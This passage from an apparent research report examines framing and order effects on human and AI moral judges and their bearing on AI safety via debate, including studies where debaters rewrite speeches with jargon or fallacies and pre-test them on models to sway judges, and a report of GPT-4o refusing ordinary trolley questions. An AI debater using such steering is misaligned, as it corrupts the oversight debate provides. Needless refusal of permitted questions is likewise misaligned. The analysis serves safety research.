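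Persuasion cues changed fewer verdicts but pushed them in more predictable directions. Adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest such shift. Having narrators defend themselves tended to backfire. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious, and ended his post by asking whether he was in the wrong. When the rewritten post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. But some of these cues give the judge new evidence. For example, a judge may be right to take into account a remark that the other person has behaved this way before.

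The answer format had the largest effect, but the debate's organizer controls it, not the debaters. The 55% figure for posts without instructions is less certain than the others because the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of these answers agreed only 66.1% of the time. The figures for moving the instructions or asking for the explanation first don't have this problem.

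Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. These changed 19.4% of their verdicts. The ordinary models averaged 12.4% when the posts were rewritten, but the reasoning models judged a sample balanced across the four main verdicts, which contained more of the ambiguous cases, so the comparison is unfair to them. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three answer formats, its three verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Difficult cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. As with the philosophers who had to wait 15 seconds, there is no sign that longer thought made the judgments stable.

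### Trolley questions for AI judges

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how much a conclusion about a model can depend on one prompt. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. They told each model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. Himmelreich repeated the test on four OpenAI models and then changed the prompt in three ways: asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", describing the case in full instead of naming it, and asking whether the act was morally permissible. Each figure in the table comes from 100 requests.

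| Model and case | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% yes | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trolley | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini, trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3, trolley | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, Footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Footbridge | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, Footbridge | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
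| o3, Footbridge | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o's swing from 14% to 100% came mostly from giving clear answers more often, rather than from a change of moral opinion. With the original prompt, it refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training that responds to requests for personal advice. Refusals also explain some, but not all, of the change in o3-mini's answers about Footbridge. When o3-mini did answer the original prompt, it said no six times as often as yes, but with a full description it said yes 71% of the time.

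GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on Footbridge is harder to interpret. Something can be permissible without being what a person should do, so the two questions might deserve different answers. But the model also answered yes to every version of the trolley question, including one in which Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its answers on that case were steady because it tended to say yes, not because it had a stable judgment about trolleys. Researchers who only test whether an AI judge answers consistently could mistake this tendency for resistance to steering.

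The reasoning models gave steadier answers than GPT-4o to the trolley question, but their answers about Footbridge varied widely. So a model's results on one case are weak evidence of how it will react to another.

### Taking sides as a judge

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that asking a model a disputed question directly would be a misleading way to check it for balance. They collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas where no more than 70% of the people asked chose the same answer. Five models then took three roles: answering the questions directly, judging arguments for each side, and debating. Every role allowed neutral answers or ties.

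The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side as judges or debaters. The arguments seem to matter, because GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores when Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" or "no". In their main tests, the judges based their assessments on the quality of the reasoning and how the arguments were presented.

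That should worry anyone who wants a debate to be decided on its merits, but in full debates, judges tended to keep the position they started with, whichever models were debating. This makes them hard to steer, but also hard to persuade with a good argument. Radharapu and colleagues did not test different wordings of the same case, so their results don't show how much a debater could sway such a judge by rewording a case.

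### Comparing people and models

The two kinds of judge have been through different tests, which limits the comparison.

| What changes | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lives lost | Philosophers' preference for the gamble moved by 47 points, other academics' by 40 | Not part of these experiments |
| A harsher case comes first | Switch looked worse by d = 0.62, with no detectable difference between philosophers and others | Not part of these experiments |
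| Who acts or narrates | No significant effect in Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment | 24.3% of verdicts changed, partly because the forum's language changed too |
| Added options | Ethicists' approval of the push was 32% without them and 55% after them | Not part of these experiments |
| More time or reasoning | Order and wording mattered as much as before | Verdicts still changed often |

People and AI judges differ most clearly in how they respond to changes in viewpoint. Horvath and Wiegmann found no detectable effect on people when they changed who acts in a story, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the narrator strongly affected AI judges. Even here the tests differed, since people read one short story about a life-or-death choice and the models read long accounts of everyday quarrels.

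The numbers also measure different things, since most figures for people show only the net change between two groups, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva count every changed verdict. Persuasion cues changed 10.8% of verdicts, but the most effective cue moved the share blaming the narrator by only 4.3 percentage points. The count of changed verdicts matters more if a debater has access to the judge model, because the debater could test several versions of the case in advance and use one that changes the verdict in its favour.

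The 2026 studies by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva and by Himmelreich tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may be more or less sensitive to presentation, so the percentages should not be applied to them. Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently over time. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. Anyone who relied on an AI judge to train debaters would therefore have to measure its sensitivity throughout training.

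## When a changed reaction is an error and when it is learning

People and AI models both change their verdicts when someone presents a case differently, but a changed verdict isn't always a mistake. Suppose a judge approves of turning the trolley in Switch, reads Footbridge, and then doubts the first verdict. The debater may have pointed out something the judge had overlooked, or may have talked the judge out of a sound judgment. Without an answer key, we can't tell which happened unless we have some account of which changes a reasonable judge would make.

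### The argument that moral intuitions are unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects, in which he includes order effects, make many moral intuitions unreliable. Demaree-Cotton, who rejects the argument, sets it out in five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
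2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that step 3 is true.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

The conclusion allows people to keep believing that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong, provided they can infer this from something else they have reason to accept. A debate judge therefore couldn't settle a point just by recoiling from the push, and a debater would also have to supply an argument.

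The second step is the most disputed. Philosophers have no agreed list of moral truths to check verdicts against, but inconsistent verdicts show that there is an error even without such a list. Someone who thinks it is wrong to turn the trolley is committed to thinking so however the case is told, even if, to use Demaree-Cotton's example, it is told in a Scottish accent. If the same person would have called it permissible had the case been described in terms of "saving" instead of "killing", one of the two verdicts must be false.

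### Counting the judgments that flip

Demaree-Cotton accepts step 1 for the sake of argument, but objects that steps 2 and 3 ignore how large the effects are. People are justified in believing most of what they see, even though their eyesight sometimes misleads them. On her view, framing undermines an intuition only if a change in presentation alone would have been likely enough to reverse the person's verdict.

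Demaree-Cotton uses the difference between two groups to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person's verdict depends on the description. Suppose 90% of people call an act right under description A, but only 20% do under description B. Out of every 100 people, 20 would call it right under both descriptions, 10 would call it wrong under both, and 70 would change their answer. The chance is therefore 70%, which she agrees is too high.

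The risk depends on which answer a person gives. Of the 90 people who say "right" under A, 70 (78%) would have changed their answer under B, while none of the 10 who say "wrong" would have. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know whether a description has favoured the answer they gave.

She then applied the method to published experiments, including several on trolley cases.

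| Verdict | Switch read first | Footbridge read first | Would not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley in Switch is acceptable | 94% | 78% | 84% |
| Turning the train in Switch is wrong (Göttingen experiment) | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Turning the trolley in the Loop is not permissible | 34% | 56% | 78% |
| Pushing the man in Footbridge is acceptable | 46% | 48% | No significant difference |

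Across the 30 statistically significant effects Demaree-Cotton found, an average of 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of being false is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton concludes that the experiments don't show a chance of error close to that.

The method gives only a minimum because some people may move against the trend. In the example with 90% and 20%, as many as 90 people in 100 could have changed their answer. In the Göttingen experiment, the two totals for Switch are compatible with any share of changed answers from 36% to 100%.

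A debate also differs from an experiment because a debater, rather than chance, can choose the presentation. Suppose 20% of judges would give a different verdict depending on which version they read. If chance decides the version, about half of those judges reach the false verdict, so presentation causes errors in about 10% of all verdicts. A debater defending the false answer could choose the version that misleads all 20%. Using several effects at once might mislead even more judges. If three effects each had an independent 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, though nobody knows whether the effects combine this way.

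Demaree-Cotton also expects framing to matter less for strongly held views, such as the view that torturing a child is wrong. She is probably right, and this supports her defence of moral intuitions in general. It gives less support to relying on intuitions in debate, because people have little reason to debate questions on which everyone is already sure.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

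When wording changes a verdict, the change may be reasonable. Sher and McKenzie (2006) point out in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a speaker's choice of words can itself be informative. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other, but they are *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie argue that responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only if they are equivalent in this stricter sense.

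The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team described by either its success rate or its failure rate. People allocate more money to the team when they read about its successes. But speakers tend to mention what stands out to them, so they are more likely to describe a good team by its successes. Suppose they do this for 80% of good teams and 40% of poor ones, and that half of all teams are good. A team described by its successes then has a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67% chance of being good, so a listener is right to think better of it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar inference, in which calling ground beef "75% lean" can imply that ground beef is usually less lean than that.

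A judge can learn from a speaker's framing only if the framing depends on the facts. An agent paid to promote every team would describe all of them by their successes, so hearing that description would leave the chance that a given team is good at 50%. Bob is in the same position. He has to defend turning the trolley, so he will write about "saving five" whether or not turning it is right. A judge who gives his words the weight they would have in ordinary conversation makes a mistake.

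If a judge's verdict on Switch changes when "save" is replaced with "kill", the change is hard to defend as learning. Both versions state who lives and who dies, so the verb could reveal only how the speaker sees the act, and the judge already knows which side each debater is on. A changed verdict is easier to defend in Footbridge, because "a little shove" suggests less violence than "hurls". A judge who condemns the hurling more strongly may be responding to a supposed fact about how the man was pushed. In that case, the debaters should settle how he was pushed before asking for a verdict.

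Sher and McKenzie's argument concerns descriptions of a single feature, such as a success rate. They leave open whether it extends to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem.

### Order effects as updating

Horne and Livengood offer a similar defence of some order effects in *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism* (2017), arguing that they are reasonable updating. A juror who hears a second witness may rightly reconsider the first, and a reader may likewise learn something from Footbridge that bears on Switch.

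If so, most of the experiments make the wrong comparison. They compare people who have read only Switch with people who have read Footbridge and then Switch, and these two groups have considered different things. A reasonable person's final view should depend on what they have considered but not on the order in which they considered it:

P(H | A, B) = P(H | B, A),

where H is the claim that turning the trolley is permissible, and A and B are whatever the person learned from the two cases. Testing this would mean asking both groups about Switch again after they had read both cases. In the Göttingen experiment, participants couldn't go back and revise their answers, so nobody knows whether the groups would have ended up agreeing.

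Updating could explain why order affects Switch much more than Footbridge. Someone almost certain that the push is wrong has little reason to reconsider after approving of Switch, while someone unsure about Switch might reconsider after condemning the push. But other results fit this explanation badly. Reading Switch first didn't significantly change ratings of Footbridge even when people were unsure about it, and reading Footbridge first didn't lower ratings of PosPush, although a lesson about killing one person to save several should apply there too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that order affected philosophers who had known the cases for years just as much, although they had nothing new to learn from reading Footbridge again. A defender could reply that experts can also benefit from a reminder.

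Order clearly affects what people say about Switch when they read it, but there is no solid evidence that it affects what they think once they have considered everything. The closest thing to a test of this is the question about the doctrine of double effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked at the end of their studies. Order changed philosophers' answers in the 2012 study but not in the 2015 one.

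The lecture notes *Framing Effects* suggest that Thomson might welcome these results, because one case could draw attention to the causal structure of another and so reveal a morally relevant difference. That may happen when a philosopher compares the cases deliberately. In the experiments, however, people who read Footbridge first were more likely to rate the two acts the same, so this order seems to hide the difference that interested Thomson.

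### Two reactions in one person

These arguments mostly assume that a person has one intuition about a case at a time, and that presentation changes it. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) proposes that on long-disputed philosophical questions, one person often has both opposing intuitions at once. He suggests that when a survey forces people to choose, a separate mental process determines their answer.

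Some evidence comes from studies that let people express both views. In one, participants rated statements about free will separately instead of choosing between them. Most agreed that deciding on the basis of your own values is enough to make you the ultimate source of your decisions, and also that it is not enough unless you had the final say about those values. Another study used the Ship of Theseus, a ship whose owner gradually replaces every plank and later builds a second ship from the old ones. Many people picked the first ship and many picked the second when they had to say which was the original, but most said it made sense to call either one the original when they had that option.

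Neither result is conclusive. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would produce the pattern in the free will study. It is also easier to grant that a claim "makes sense" than that it is true. Knobe calls the overall evidence "moderate" and expects that some people who disagree really do have different intuitions, for example because they know different facts.

For trolley cases, Knobe relies mainly on theories of how people make such judgments. In one theory, people evaluate the push in Footbridge through two processes. They predict its consequences, which favours saving the five, and they apply a value they have learned to attach to pushing someone, which counts against it. If both processes finish, the judge feels drawn both ways. This would help explain why adding options made ethicists more willing to approve of the push. If the judge already had a reaction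 in favour of saving more people, Bob would not need to create one.

A presentation may therefore *select* one of the judge's reactions. That makes it harder to say that Bob has misled anyone, since a judge who approves of the push is expressing a view they find plausible. But the verdict leaves out the judge's conflicting reaction, which Alice could have drawn out and the judge would also have recognized as their own. Knobe argues that the share of people who choose each answer has little philosophical significance in such cases, because they all start from the same conflict and resolve it in a few seconds. A judge's verdict would likewise have little significance if they resolved the conflict under the influence of the last paragraph they read.

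Kahneman doubted that people always have an underlying reaction to a case that doesn't depend on how it is described. If Knobe is right, they often have two, and a debate could aim to bring out both and then argue about which to trust. For some questions, each may be correct in a different sense.

### Arguing for the verdict

If intuitions conflict or are easy to influence, debaters could rely on them less. Some philosophers think their profession already does this. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, defends Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen's view that philosophers usually argue for their verdicts about cases and don't simply appeal to what seems intuitive.

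Horvath's main example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and so believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is in fact driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet Gettier says Smith does not know it. He gives the reason that the belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence", rather than asking readers to consult their feelings.

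Critics reply that every argument needs premises, which must eventually rest on intuition. Horvath answers that these premises are often general, such as that knowledge is incompatible with accidentally true belief, whereas experiments have mostly tested verdicts about particular cases. That is a fair point about the experiments, but it doesn't show that intuitions about general principles are more reliable. Horvath also admits that some philosophers, including Kamm, openly rely on intuition, and that nobody knows how common each practice is.

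Horvath thinks philosophers should always argue for disputed verdicts, because others can respond to a stated reason. If one person simply finds a claim intuitive and another doesn't, they have nothing further to discuss. Arguments also seem to influence people's verdicts. An early experiment found that arguments for and against made no difference to judgments about a case like Gettier's, but Horvath and Wiegmann found a clear effect when they used better arguments.

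To follow this rule, Bob would have to present the Loop, say which feature of it makes turning the trolley permissible, and state that as a principle covering other cases. He might say that redirecting an existing threat is permissible even when the rescue depends on the person it hits. Alice could then look for a case where applying the principle would be unacceptable. Bob's choice of words would matter less, because the judge could assess the principle as well as the story.

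The rule doesn't remove the problem, since Alice's counterexample would be another case and she would choose its wording. Bob could also attach a respectable argument to a story when the judge is really persuaded by the story. One way to check for this is to restate the case in the opponent's words and see whether the judge still finds the argument convincing.

### A working standard for a fair verdict

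These arguments suggest that in debates without an answer key, a fair verdict on a case is the one the judge would keep after seeing all equivalent presentations of it. Presentations are equivalent if they give the same relevant facts and the same reasons. A debater has misled the judge if the chosen presentation produces a verdict that the judge would drop after seeing the others. If the judge would keep the new verdict and can give a reason for it, the debater has probably taught them something.

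Suppose a judge condemns turning the trolley in Switch after Alice has presented Footbridge. To apply the standard, the judge would read Switch in both Alice's words and Bob's, and reconsider it alongside Footbridge without having to stand by the earlier answer. If the judge now approves of turning the trolley, the order in which Alice presented the cases had misled them. If they still condemn it, perhaps because the person on the side track was in no danger until somebody turned the trolley, they have changed their mind for a reason that Bob can dispute. If they feel torn, it is fair to conclude that the case doesn't settle the question.

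A stable verdict can still be false. GPT-4o-mini approved of turning the trolley under every wording, but only because it tended to say yes. The standard can detect some errors without our knowing the correct answer, but it can't confirm that a verdict is right.

Showing a judge every version of a case at once can also change the judge's intuitions, so it is not a neutral presentation. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies (719 participants in total) that compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who judged them side by side rated it as better. Seeing both acts together may have helped people notice the number of lives saved, or it may have led them to give that number too much weight.

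Some judges may never reach a verdict that they "would keep". Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. On average, 14% of verdicts moved to the opposite side, and 54% of participants reversed at least one. These changes do not look like learning. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had reversed a verdict were more likely to reverse it again. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind. A debate could put each case to the judge more than once and give no weight to a case on which the answers keep changing, but the debaters would then need another way to settle their dispute.

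The hardest problem is deciding which presentations are equivalent. Almost everyone agrees that wording and order are irrelevant in themselves, but people disagree about whether it matters that "you" and not "Jim" must act, or that the agent has a third option. Demaree-Cotton notes that what counts as a mere difference in framing depends on what one takes to be morally relevant. A strict utilitarian, who cares only about consequences, could say that Switch and Footbridge are the same case told in two ways, since one person dies and five live in both. On that view, judges who answer them differently are showing a framing effect. Alice would say the judges have noticed the difference that the debate is about. The standard can't settle that disagreement, so it should cover only the differences that both debaters accept as irrelevant. If Bob thinks the extra track in the Loop makes no difference,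 he has to argue for that claim.

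## What an opposing debater can correct

Debate is meant to counter steering by showing the judge at least two equivalent presentations of a case, though never all of them, because each debater has a reason to supply what the other left out. An opposing debater may be able to undo a description's effect on the judge even when the description is accurate and so can't be refuted. How much they can undo depends on the kind of steering.

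### Replies to a steered case

Suppose Bob has presented the Loop as a story about saving five people, added a third track with three people on it, and asked which way the trolley should go. The judge has picked the track with one heavy man, and it is now Alice's turn.

Alice can counter Bob's framing by retelling the case. If Bob wrote that turning the trolley saves five people, Alice can write that it kills a man and uses his body as a brake. The judge can then see that neither wording is neutral. Retelling should also help against selective detail, since Alice can describe the man as fully as Bob described the five.

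Alice can offer a mirror case, one that resembles Bob's but prompts the opposite intuition. She could use the same junction without the third track, just as De Brigard answered Nozick's experience machine with a reversed version. A judge who reacts differently to the two versions has to decide which reaction to trust. But Bob can deny that the second case mirrors the first, perhaps by arguing that the third track changes what is permissible.

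Alice can tell the judge that people approve of the sacrifice more often when the list of options is longer. This warning takes only a sentence, but the evidence that it works is poor. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less affected by them. A judge who believes the warning still has to guess how much to correct, because they can't know how they would have reacted to the shorter list. They may also overcorrect, which gives a debater a reason to accuse an opponent who has done nothing unusual.

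Finally, Alice can ask for the reason behind the reaction, namely what makes turning the trolley permissible in the Loop. If Bob has no answer, the judge has grounds to give the reaction less weight, and if he does, Alice can attack it. This reply works against any kind of steering, but it has two weaknesses. People are good at finding a principle to fit a verdict they have already reached, and some sound moral reactions come without a reason anyone can state on the spot.

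| What the opponent did | Most promising reply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Described the act as saving | Retell it as killing | Much of the effect should go |
| Described one party vividly | Describe the other just as fully | Some of the effect should go, though this is a guess |
| Added a third option | Present the case without it | The judge has two reactions to compare |
| Hinted that the victim was to blame | Ask what the judge is assuming, then agree on the facts | The effect should go if the judge can say what they assumed |
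| Told a story about a murderer instead of asking a general question | Ask the general question | The judge has two reactions to compare |
| Presented a harsher case first | Present a milder case and ask for the reason | Part of the effect probably remains |

### A harsher case is hard to take back

Both debaters can use wording equally well, because Alice can describe as killing anything Bob describes as saving. The order of trolley cases favors one side, because seeing Footbridge first lowers approval of Switch, while seeing Switch first has little effect on approval of Footbridge.

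Wiegmann and Waldmann's averages give a rough idea of what this costs Bob. Reading Footbridge first lowered Switch by 0.89 from its usual 4.40, while their best counterweight, PosPush (pushing three people out of a train's way), raised it by 0.41. Suppose Alice presents Footbridge, Bob replies with PosPush, and the two effects simply add up. Switch would then score

4.40 − 0.89 + 0.41 = 3.92,

so Bob would have recovered less than half of what he lost. Nobody has tested this sequence, and the rise from PosPush was itself barely significant, so the true recovery could be smaller still.

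Speaking first would not solve Bob's problem, because the judge decides about the Loop at the end of the debate and Alice only needs the judge to have read Footbridge before then. Bob can't make the judge forget it, and asking the judge to ignore it brings it back to mind. His best defence may be to get the judge's verdict on the Loop before Alice mentions Footbridge, but the judge can revise that verdict later.

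Demanding a reason is of limited help to Bob, because Alice can answer that it is wrong to use a person's death as a means. Bob's obvious counterexample is the Loop, but it is weaker if Footbridge has already made the judge more doubtful about the Loop.

Some of what remains may be learning and not error, but Bob's replies give the judge no way to separate the two.

### Competing frames in politics

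Political scientists have studied rival presentations of an issue for longer than AI researchers have, because voters usually hear from more than one party. But political scientists use "frame" more broadly than this report does. Rival political frames often emphasize different considerations, such as free speech or public safety, so they give people different reasons as well as different wording.

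In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that most framing experiments showed each person only one side. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, they asked people about issues such as whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Some read a question that stressed free speech, some read one that stressed the risk of violence, and some read both. People who read only one framing shifted toward the position it favored. People who read both tended to choose the position that fit the values they already held.

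That is close to what debate needs, since debate aims for what people would choose on reflection. But it assumes that people have a settled value to fall back on. Someone thinking about a rally may already care more about order than about free speech, while a judge reading the Loop case for the first time may have only two conflicting reactions.

James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation*, also from 2004, tested something closer to a change of wording in a trolley case, using logically equivalent versions of problems such as the disease problem. Some participants read one version, some also read the opposite version, and others discussed the problem in small groups. The usual framing effects largely disappeared when people had read both versions, and they shrank when people talked with others who had read the opposite one. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced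 them less. So Alice has good reason to retell Bob's case in her own words.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman then studied what happens when one frame is more persuasive than the other. They first had people rate how persuasive various frames were, then tested strong and weak ones against each other on urban growth and an extremist rally. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often, and a weak frame sometimes backfired when it opposed a strong one. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

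"Strong" here means persuasive to the audience, not necessarily sound. If Alice's best case is more persuasive than Bob's, giving Bob equal time will not make up the difference. This is a second reason to expect Footbridge to keep influencing the judge after a rebuttal, since PosPush is a much weaker answer to it than "killing" is to "saving".

### Detective debates with one side altered

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rhetoric in AI debate. It generated 68 written debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. Each debater had three turns, first to set out facts, then to make an accusation, and then to rebut the other side.

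For each story, Liu and colleagues kept one debate as a baseline, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others, so they could separate being persuasive from being correct.

The study recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, mostly for reading implausibly fast. The other 369 each read one debate and named a culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

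| Intervention | What the rewritten side did | Shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept tying its argument to facts from its opening speech | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relied on one flawed pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

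None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. Only 72 to 76 people judged each one, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably, and there was no evidence that the four differed. The pooled result therefore shows that the mixture worked, but not which techniques were responsible. Only jargon clearly counts as presentation in the sense used here. Verbosity also added a reason, and a fallacy is a bad argument, which an opponent could expose like any other.

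The 8.6 figure also depends on how Liu and colleagues define the shift. They take half the difference between the first speaker's win rate when its own speeches were rewritten (66.9%) and its win rate when its opponent's were (49.7%). The baseline debates complicate this measure.

| Side with rewritten speeches | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
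| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Compared with the baseline, rewriting did not help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. The baseline group is small, so this difference between the speakers may be partly chance. It could also mean that these techniques mostly help a side that is otherwise losing.

Liu and colleagues also tested each rewritten debate on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of jargon or length used without such testing. They may be a better estimate of the effect when a debater can test its speeches on a model before using them on a person.

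When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument and could not mention the jargon or the fallacy. The experiment shows that an effect of presentation can survive the presence of an opponent, but it doesn't show that the effect would survive a reply aimed at it, so Alice's four replies remain untested.

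### Judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased, meaning that its style or reasoning might sway a judge unfairly. Of the 297 people who read a rewritten debate, 88 correctly picked the rewritten side. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other 209 (p = 0.014).

This is weak support for naming the effect, for two reasons. The question came after the verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be more willing to call that debater biased. Also, the people who noticed were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% correct against 51% for the rest. That makes sense, since the rewritten side was telling the truth in about half of the debates. Discounting a slanted speaker protects judges from slant, but it also leads them to reject true answers when the argument for them is slanted.

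Judges were also poor at telling slanted debates from ordinary ones. In the rewritten debates, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% in the baseline debates, where Liu and colleagues had added none. Only 33 people identified both the side and the technique. People who knew a technique by name were just as likely to follow it. A judge may well believe Alice when she says Bob is steering, but would probably believe her almost as readily if he weren't.

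Evidence helped judges more than suspicion did. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. The gap was widest in a story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. Some of the overall gap reflects differences between the stories, because few judges cited physical evidence in the two that people found hardest. Judges who cited physical evidence still sided with the rewritten debater 69% of the time.

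### Debates about scientific facts

Results from other experiments on debate as a whole are more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. Accuracy among the 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), as 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it.

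For comparison, 80 other people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements, which might be the false one. Their accuracy did not improve, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

An earlier experiment found much the same on a subject where people held stronger views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims about the disease with help from either two AI debaters or one adviser.

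| Study | Help | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Same study | Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Same study | Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Same study | Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
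| Same study | Single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the largest in the table, partly because that group happened to start low. Two other groups in the same study read debates the same way before moving on to a discussion, and they improved less. Together, the three groups went from 48% to 59% correct. That is a useful gain, but about four people in ten still chose the false statement after hearing a capable debater argue for the true one.

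Rahman and colleagues also show that an opponent protects judges who start out right. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% of debates. When a single adviser argued against a correct answer, about half of all judges gave it up.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In the 2026 experiments, when Carro and colleagues did not give the models a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that change was not significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and these models probably knew many of the facts already.

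### Who speaks last, and which side they choose

A debater can retell a case only if it has a turn left. When the two sides alternate, the last speaker can describe the Loop again, and the judge decides with that description fresh in mind.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested speaking order on 145 questions without an answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four AI models debated in every pairing, and a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates.

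Having the last word may not be the whole explanation. Before each debate, the first speaker chose which position to defend, and the second speaker got the other one. The researchers had told the debaters that the judge was a particular kind of person, with an outlook designed to clash with the first speaker's own views. That often led the first speaker to pick a position it had earlier rejected. But the actual judge had no such outlook and had instructions to be objective. The first speaker may therefore have lost some debates because it chose its position to please the judge it had been told about.

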